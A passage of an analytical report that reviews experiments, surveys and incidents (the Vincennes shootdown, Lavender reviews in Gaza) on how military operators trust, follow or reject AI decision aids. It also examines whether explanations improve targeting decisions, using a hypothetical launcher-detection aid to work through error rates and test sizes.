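Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or switch their answer. A note said the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through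 it. The researchers randomized all of this, including whether the advice was correct, so it was right about half the time.

These are the results for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
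| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is more useful to a designer because following advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Its estimate adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice score, and background and beliefs about AI.

Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. The measure is too broad to support this, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, so the advice was correct in about 258, and the researchers counted 229 as aversion. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in most of the 229 rounds they probably agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their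 answer. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

The measure of automation bias has the opposite problem because it leaves out people who first answered wrongly and then received advice that agreed with them. An analyst who mistakes a tanker for a launcher, and sees that the aid has made the same mistake, will also forward it as a launcher.

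Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The public hardly responded to either the testing description or the type of adviser. These rates come from the paper's text; its tables list overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, and the paper gives no reason for the discrepancy. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about testing, and they might respond just as much to a supplier's exaggerated claims.

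It is unclear why the cadets did better than the public. The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it does not show that training was the reason. West Point does teach all its cadets about AI, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline. The cadets were also more often male and more often studying science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were much better at the task as well. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

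The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, participants' background in AI did not measurably affect how often they followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Trainee officers deciding whether to shoot

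In 2024, researchers in Canberra showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account of the study. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports the same participants and the same table of results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

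Each participant played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from 500 metres away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached and produced a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had labels imitating those of Athena AI, the Australian system that warns operators about unlawful targets. The labels could be correct or incorrect.

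The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 participants. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Footage | Correct label | Incorrect label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Dark and blurred | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

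The paper presents these as results for the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they match the totals for both series. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but this does not prove that labels have no effect. The blurred round had only 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels is about 12 percentage points either way.

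The camera had an unusual shape, and participants often mistook it for a weapon. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when a person in military clothing appeared in clear footage, participants decided correctly 94 per cent of the time if the object was a rifle but only 32 per cent if it was the camera, which means they shot the person holding it about two times in three. A correct label could have helped greatly with the camera. The researchers assumed in their model that labels have the same effect whatever the person is holding, so they could have missed an effect limited to the camera.

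Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that, in clear footage, participants decided correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. This interpretation contradicts their own model. The figures make more sense as the percentages of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, participants who held fire were nearly always right, and almost a third of the shots were at someone who posed no threat.

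Ignoring the labels was reasonable in this experiment, because half of them were wrong and the briefing had warned participants that they might be. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The result therefore applies to labels that users know to be unreliable. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time might influence users much more. The researchers suggest testing labels that are 80 per cent accurate next.

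### What officers say they trust

Surveys of trust are easier to run than experiments on decisions, but they measure something different. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw many of their generals and admirals. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article about the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

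He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a product at once to find out which ones matter. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each feature changed them:

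| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | about +0.10 |

The effect of civilian deaths is equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no measurable difference. The nine features did not include the system's ability to explain itself, so the survey provides no evidence on whether explanations would raise officers' trust.

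Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" that Army forces were using against an enemy, not about advice to commanders. He argues that their attitudes probably apply to strategic decisions too, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategy. That is plausible, but he did not test it. In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 trainees in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems.

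Nobody in these surveys received advice or made a decision, and the other two experiments suggest that stated trust does not predict behaviour well. The West Point cadets and the public had almost the same average trust score, 0.61 and 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the Australian experiment's blurred round, participants said in 45 per cent of responses about incorrect labels that the labels had harmed the decision, but the decisions were no worse. The launcher team will learn little about whether analysts will notice a tanker by asking them whether they trust the aid.

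### The Vincennes shootdown

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar and other data to track many aircraft at once. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

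The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the warship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's position, speed and height accurately. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to make that judgement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the system had never been advertised as having that ability. One operator reported an Iranian F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military transponder code. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and he had left it pointed at the airport, which the Iranian military also used.

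Other crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The ship's tapes show that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet at a fairly steady 380 knots. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that does not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the height on his console, but he relied on colleagues he trusted. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

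The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, because the aircraft was still unidentified, close and not answering warnings.

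The military conducted this inquiry itself and did not have the airliner's flight recorder, but the inquiry did correct the first official account. Crowe had initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

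The case suggests that people under pressure can misread accurate data and then convince one another of their mistake. It is weaker evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was.

### Short reviews of targets in Gaza

The usual modern example of automation bias is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that suggested people as possible targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this and said that its analysts had to verify each target independently.

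Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But they make this point only in a footnote and describe the controversy as outside their paper's scope. Public evidence is too limited to establish how long reviews usually took.

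Even if the reports are accurate, a short review does not by itself show automation bias. The reviewers may have trusted Lavender too much, or they may have doubted it but followed orders to approve its suggestions. Better training might reduce excessive trust, but it would not change the orders, which are a matter of policy. In either case, the review would be a weak safeguard. An analyst may be able to tell a launcher from a tanker in 30 seconds, but checking whether someone belongs to an armed group requires reading the intelligence about them.

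### From experiments to combat

Small differences in how analysts respond can determine whether a system is acceptable. With the stricter threshold, the launcher aid raises 17 true alerts and about 5 false ones per batch. If the analyst confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts and accepts false ones as often as the cadets switched to wrong advice, about 1 forwarded sighting in 41 will be wrong. If the analyst accepts false alerts as often as the public switched to wrong advice, it will be 1 in 19, just over the targeting staff's limit of 1 in 20.

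Neither rate is a safe prediction for a real analyst, however. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI independently make the same mistake. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas the launcher analyst sees the aid's box from the start and may find it harder to form an independent view.

The advice in both experiments was wrong much more often than a good system's would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when people used consistently accurate systems than when accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the aid get 500 flags right may check the next one less carefully than a cadet who has used it for ten minutes.

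The participants were also safe, rested and doing one task. Some of the Australian trainees complained that the clips felt slow, whereas the captain of the Vincennes was fighting a second battle at the same time. Each participant worked alone, so the experiments could not reproduce how a false report spread through the ship's crew. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not alert them, such as a launcher in an image that the aid did not flag.

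Experiments can measure things that investigations of real cases cannot. The West Point researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so they could measure how often people switched to following wrong advice. An investigation of one shootdown cannot establish how often this happens, or what the same crew would have done with different equipment.

The launcher team can get a better estimate by testing its own analysts on the aid without explanations, in two-hour sessions, with launchers as rare as they will be in use. The analysts should also judge some of the images without the aid's flags. Otherwise, when an analyst forwards a tanker, the team will not know whether the analyst would have made the same mistake without the aid.

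## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

After testing how its analysts decide without explanations, the launcher team can add explanations and repeat the test. The result will depend on what the team measures. In one convoy simulation, adding a short reason to the advice cut acceptance of wrong advice by about two thirds. In a second simulation, adding reasons made no clear difference. The largest study with military personnel measured how often they approved strikes, not how often they were right.

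### Liking, trust, acceptance and correct decisions

An explanation can change four outcomes, and studies often treat evidence about one as evidence about the others:

| Outcome | Usual measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the system | Ratings of usefulness or preference | Whether people follow its advice |
| Trusting it | Answers to a questionnaire | Whether it deserves the trust |
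| Accepting its advice | Share of recommendations followed | Whether the recommendations were right |
| Deciding correctly | Share of decisions that match a known answer | Which kind of error people make |

According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency wanted the programme to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, but a user can do any one of these without the others.

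Operators can also understand a system without doing the task well. In the chest-image study that Turek describes, after seeing examples chosen to explain the algorithm's decisions, radiologists could predict its answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Predicting the algorithm's answer is useful to a tester, but an analyst who learns which trucks the launcher aid tends to flag has not necessarily become better at recognising launchers.

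### More correct decisions, and more accepted errors

Even the share of correct decisions can hide a problem. Suppose the launcher aid raises 100 flags, of which 80 are right, and the analyst accepts or rejects each one. The team adds explanations, and acceptance rises from 70 to 85 per cent of the right flags and from 40 to 70 per cent of the wrong ones:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
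|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 74 |
| Share of accepted flags that are wrong | 12.5% | 17% |

The analyst makes 6 more correct decisions with the explanations, which would look like a success in a study that reported only this total. But the analyst also forwards 14 vehicles that are not launchers, up from 8, because the explanations have made the analyst more willing to accept any flag, right or wrong. The analyst used to accept right flags 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and now the gap is 15 points. With or without explanations, the analyst makes fewer correct decisions than the 80 that would come from accepting every flag.

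The total rises only because most of the flags are right. If p is the share of advice that is right, ΔR the change in acceptance of right advice and ΔW the change in acceptance of wrong advice, then:

change in correct decisions = p × ΔR − (1 − p) × ΔW

If a decision aid is right 80% of the time, and its explanations lead operators to make 15 more correct decisions per 100 when it is right but 30 fewer when it is wrong, the net effect is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6 more correct decisions per 100. The gain disappears if the aid is right only two thirds of the time, and below that the same explanations make decisions worse. A result from a very accurate system may therefore not carry over to a system used in unfamiliar terrain, where accuracy may be lower.

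The total also treats both errors as equally bad. The 0.8 threshold implied that accepting a tanker is four times as harmful as rejecting a launcher. If these errors count as 4 units and 1 unit of harm, the analyst causes 24 + 32 = 56 units without explanations and 12 + 56 = 68 with them. By this measure the explanations increased harm, although the analyst made more correct decisions with them.

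### "Black Box Warfare"

The largest experimental study of explanations with military participants is *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, describes an experimental survey by legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or less because of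 its limits and their doubts about who would be accountable.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

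The "explanation" seems to have been evidence about the target. According to a reader's summary of the article, posted as a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment showed strike scenarios with three points of source data. A comparable display for the launcher aid might list the photograph, a radar detection at the same place and a sighting from the day before. Such a list does not show how the system weighed the evidence, and it would be faithful only if the system had based its recommendation on those three items. Another commenter asks how an analyst who sees some of the inputs could tell whether the system had withheld others.

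The gap can close because explanations lead participants to approve more strikes or because they lead them to approve fewer. Suppose participants approve 60 per cent of strikes that human analysts recommend and 50 per cent of those that an AI recommends. The gap disappears if approval of the AI's strikes rises to 60 per cent or if approval of the analysts' strikes falls to 50 per cent. The researchers describe the result as a reduction in algorithm aversion, which better fits a rise in approval of the AI's strikes. They also report that the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, which could have moved approval in either direction.

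The comment suggests that only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the estimated effect of the explanations comes from comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants or scenarios could account for part of it.

Shereshevsky describes the outcome as approval of strikes and mentions no right answer for any scenario, so the study measures approval rather than accuracy. It cannot show whether explanations helped participants reject a mistaken target. It also cannot establish algorithm aversion, because that requires knowing how accurate the advice was. It does establish a preference for human sources. If the AI system makes more mistakes than human analysts do, that preference is sensible, and an explanation that removes it does harm.

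The finding on automation bias was that participants did not favour the AI over human analysts, but they could still have trusted both too much. According to the comment on Schneier's blog, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

The result is still important because many legal and ethical writers assume that personnel will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, and a sample of this size is better evidence than an assumption. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations. Survey participants also have no commander waiting for targets, so their reluctance may not predict what they would do under orders to approve strikes quickly.

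### Two convoy experiments with right answers

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested how explanations affected decisions that had right answers. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which each participant supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the route. When the convoy came near one, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

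Messages from command sometimes showed that the hazard had cleared, in which case the detour was a mistake. Over three missions, the agent made 18 recommendations, of which 12 were right and 6 wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command, so they had reason to let the agent decide.

Each experiment had three groups of 20 people. The first group saw only the agent's recommendation. The second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how long ago the agent had received the report. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second experiment, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the agent's reasons were longer because they covered both routes and how the agent had weighed each hazard.

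These percentages come from the groups' average scores:

| | Accepted wrong advice | Accepted right advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** no reason | 54% | 93% | 78% |
| Reason | 19% | 91% | 87% |
| Reason and time of report | 44% | 94% | 82% |
| **Second experiment:** no reason | 17% | 69% | 73% |
| Reason | 15% | 68% | 74% |
| Reason and time of report | 25% | 74% | 74% |

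The reason given in the first experiment helped participants distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. They accepted far fewer wrong recommendations and almost as many right ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 39 to 72 percentage points. The fall in accepted errors was statistically significant, but the rise in correct decisions narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053).

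All three groups had the information they needed to decide correctly without the agent. The reason probably helped because it named a particular hazard, which participants could then look for in the messages from command. Reading it did not measurably slow them down, but the simulation paused while they made each decision, so they were under less time pressure than a real crew.

Showing participants the time of the report removed most of this benefit. The researchers had added it to make people think about the quality of the information, but concluded that it created ambiguity, which encouraged participants to defer to the agent. A report's age is relevant in principle, because a hazard seen six hours ago may have gone. But knowing that a report is four hours old is not enough to decide whether to accept the detour. Training in how to use the age might have helped, but the experiments did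 not test this.

In the first experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 without a reason, 54.4 with a reason and 61.6 with a reason and a time. Only the difference between the last two figures was statistically significant. Still, a team that chose between those two displays by asking users which system they trusted would have picked the one whose users accepted more than twice as many errors.

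In the second experiment, reasons had little effect on any kind of decision. The extra hazards on the map seem to have mattered more. When given no reason, participants accepted 17 per cent of wrong recommendations, compared with 54 per cent in the first experiment. But they also rejected 31 per cent of the right ones, up from 7 per cent, and their decisions were correct no more often overall. The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment.

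The second experiment could have missed a small benefit, since the margin of error on each group's average was about 1.5 decisions out of 18. The averages also hide differences between people. In the first experiment, participants who were good at mentally rotating objects made better use of the reasons than the others. In the second, participants with less working memory accepted more wrong advice.

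Although the task was military, the participants were civilians: students and local residents in Florida, with an average age of 21. A third of the agent's advice was wrong. Experienced crews with a more reliable agent might check its advice less often, or they might recognise its mistakes without an explanation.

### Supply drones and medical triage

Other studies of military tasks found less improvement in operators' decisions. COGLE, a system developed in DARPA's programme, explained the plans of simulated drones that delivered supplies to field units in the mountains. Users had to identify the better of two imperfect AI-controlled drones for a mission. The system described in words what each plan did well and why that drone could do it, and it highlighted obstacles on the map that a user might have missed.

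Participants in the user study saw these explanations after they had decided, so the study tested whether explanations taught them to choose better on later missions. The effect was small, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did. An explanation shown before the decision might help more, because the user could apply it to the case at hand. The launcher analyst would see the explanation before deciding, so COGLE's result is only indirect evidence about the aid.

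*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a triage study that measured only trust. The participants, 263 civilians without medical training, read about emergencies and chose which of two casualties to treat. They then saw what a simulated decision-maker had chosen in a similar case and rated their trust in it. Some could open an explanation by pressing a button, some saw it automatically, and some got none. DARPA funded the work under a programme on decisions that have no right answer and on which experts disagree.

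Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. Trust was lower among participants who got no explanation, whose odds were 0.64 times those of participants who had a button to display one, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference to trust compared with providing the button.

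Smith and colleagues' statistics do not support their conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, and so reinforce trust instead of creating it. If the effect of leaving out explanations did not depend on agreement, a difference as large as the one they found would still arise by chance 36 per cent of the time. The estimated effect was also larger among people who disagreed with the decision-maker. Leaving out the explanation multiplied their odds of higher trust by 0.64, compared with about 0.90 among those who agreed, where 1 would mean no effect.

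It remains plausible that people like explanations that match their own views, but this study is not good evidence of it. Higher trust is also not always desirable. If an analyst has correctly recognised a tanker and the aid classifies it as a launcher, an explanation that raises the analyst's trust in the aid does harm.

### Lessons from 12,700 participants

The teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme tested their systems on about 12,700 people. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. The participants were spread across many systems and tasks, so no single finding is based on all 12,700.

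Turek summarises what the agency learned:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- The measures can change over time.

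The first lesson is about whether users like explanations, and the next three are about how explanations affect their performance. The last is a warning about short experiments, since an analyst may study the first 20 heatmaps carefully and ignore the next 200. Turek doesn't say how large these effects are, so the lessons are more useful as hypotheses for a team to test than as predictions.

He also reports that users trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. In one example, written rules from users improved both the safety of a self-driving system and the users' trust in it. Such advice can correct the system, while an explanation can only help the user notice that it needs correcting.

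The first convoy experiment fits the lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Adding an explanation barely changed how people treated correct advice, because they already accepted 93 per cent of it without one. Nearly all the improvement came from the six wrong recommendations.

### Civilian experiments and meta-analyses

In a civilian study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

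Explanations can also distract. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them how the model calculated its price. Those who saw the calculation were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The explanation was entirely faithful to the model, so interpretable models can have this problem too.

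Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a case in which explanations did help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, people used a simulated AI to help them find the exit of a maze. How much they relied on its wrong answers depended on how hard the answers were to check. When a maze is hard to solve, a path drawn through it is much easier to check than an answer alone, but people have little reason to use an explanation that is hard to follow.

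The closest civilian parallel to the launcher aid comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of breathing failure. Some saw the AI's diagnoses alone, and others also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, so that these relied on irrelevant features such as a patient's age. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time:

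| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased models, even though they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians knew medicine well but did not reliably recognise a bad explanation. An analyst who sees a heatmap centred on a concrete pad may likewise not realise that the flag is unreliable.

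Two meta-analyses give little support to the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with unexplained advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, and explanations did not significantly change this result.

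Explanations can matter even when their average effect is near zero, because they may help people in one task and mislead them in another. A design team therefore learns more from the conditions in each experiment than from the average.

### When explanations helped, did nothing or harmed

| Condition | Effect on decisions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation points to something the user can easily check | Fewer accepted errors | First convoy experiment; mazes |
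| The user already sees detailed information about the options | Little or none | Second convoy experiment |
| The explanation arrives after the decision | Small improvement | Supply drones |
| The explanation adds a detail that users do not know how to interpret | Loss of most of the benefit | Time of report in the first convoy experiment |
| The explanation makes advice more convincing but no easier to check | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Reviews and logic questions |
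| The explanation demands too much attention | Large mistakes harder to notice | Apartment prices |
| The explanation reveals a fault that the user does not recognise | No significant protection | Clinicians with heatmaps |

These results depend more on how easily users can check an explanation than on how much information it contains. Participants could compare the short explanation "Possible roadside bomb" with a message from command. A heatmap is harder to use this way because it highlights a vehicle the launcher analyst can already see. This interpretation fits the experiments above, but researchers have not tested it directly on military image analysis.

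None of these experiments tested whether explanations help military personnel reject a wrong target. *Black Box Warfare* gave military personnel explanations but measured their approval of strikes, not whether their decisions were correct. The convoy experiments gave explanations for decisions that had right answers, but the participants were civilians. The West Point cadets and the Australian trainee officers also made decisions that had right answers, but they saw no explanations.

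The launcher team can fill this gap for its own system by randomly assigning analysts to see flags with or without explanations, and counting accepted right flags and accepted wrong flags separately. The wrong flags will determine how large the test has to be. Suppose analysts without explanations accept 20 per cent of wrong flags and the team hopes to reduce this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of significance, the team needs about this many wrong flags in each group:

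n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

With the stricter threshold, a two-hour session of eight batches contains about 40 wrong flags, so each group needs at least five sessions. It will probably need several more, because the formula assumes that decisions are independent, but an analyst who mistakes one crane for a launcher is likely to mistake the next one too.

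## Deciding what the operator should see

Before running that test, the launcher team has to decide what the analysts in the explanation group will see and consider whether analysts should see explanations at all. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations are valuable to the people who design and repair military AI but do little for those who use it in combat. The best objections to his view are that operators have to judge individual cases, obey the law and answer for mistakes.

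### Wood's argument

Wood starts with weapons that contain no AI, such as ship guns. Their crews need only to predict when the weapon will work. Opaque AI may not need explaining either. In a DARPA dogfighting competition, AI pilots outperformed human pilots in several respects, and some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque. But Wood thinks the AI pilots are unlikely to attack the wrong target in a close fight between jets.

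Other opaque systems will be used where mistakes are more likely. If such a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would be either incomplete or too long to use, because it would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target. A human supervisor faces a similar problem because there is little time to read. A short explanation leaves out subtle factors that may have caused an error, while a full one may make sense only to someone trained in computer science.

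Wood thinks that operators need long practice with one system, as a combat dog's handler does with one dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and must be leashed before he finds it. A written description of this would not help a stranger much, because a stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when food is near would not know how fast he normally sniffs.

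Wood's last argument is that explanations can create false confidence. Armed forces may assume that anyone with general training can operate an explainable system, and cut the time crews spend learning its quirks. They may also treat explainability as a formality before deployment. Wood blames the Vincennes shootdown on poor teamwork between people and machines, and doubts that explanations would have prevented it. The official inquiry largely supports him, although the Navy's plan to change the displays afterwards suggests that the displays mattered too.

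Wood supports his argument with examples and analogies, not experiments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some experimental support for his worry about false confidence. People followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Wood's dog analogy is less convincing for software that changes often. A handler works with the same dog for years, but a supplier may replace a model within months, and some of the operator's experience then no longer applies.

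### Single cases, legal duties and mistakes

Operators learn from practice how a system usually behaves, but the analyst has to decide about one vehicle. With the stricter threshold, about 78 per cent of the launcher aid's flags are right. An analyst who knows this still needs information about the particular case to tell whether a flag is wrong. That information could be a sharper photograph, so the analyst does not necessarily need to know how the model reached its answer.

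Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes the legal objection in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Commanders must judge honestly and reasonably whether a target is lawful, and take feasible steps to verify it. Sullivan argues that this is difficult if they do not know what information led to a recommendation or how the system weighed it. They must also weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack, which changes during the battle. If an opaque system does this weighing for them, they may lose control of the decision without knowing it.

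Sullivan's argument is strongest for software that combines intelligence reports about a person, because an operator cannot verify such a target by looking at a picture. It is weaker for the launcher aid, because the analyst can directly examine the photograph, which is the main evidence. In both cases, the commander mainly needs the facts about the target, which a list of sources can provide but a heatmap cannot. The safest design leaves people to weigh harm against advantage.

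The third objection concerns mistakes. Wood (2024) argues that one or more people will almost always be clearly responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. That identifies who must answer for a strike on a fuel tanker, but an investigator also needs to know why it happened. Assaad and Dorsey argue that armed forces can ensure accountability only if they consider the law throughout a system's life, including how the system fits into targeting. For the launcher aid, this means saving each image, score and explanation, along with what the analyst saw. The aid can save an explanation without displaying it, which Wood could accept because he agrees that explanations help people find the cause of a fault afterwards.

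### The agent transparency model

Researchers designing military displays often use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, use "agent" for software that acts or gives advice. By "transparency" they mean how well a display helps the operator understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. This differs from the earlier definition, which concerned access to data and records. Their model has three levels:

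- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing, what it wants to achieve and what it proposes.
- **Level 2:** why it proposes this, including the constraints it considered.
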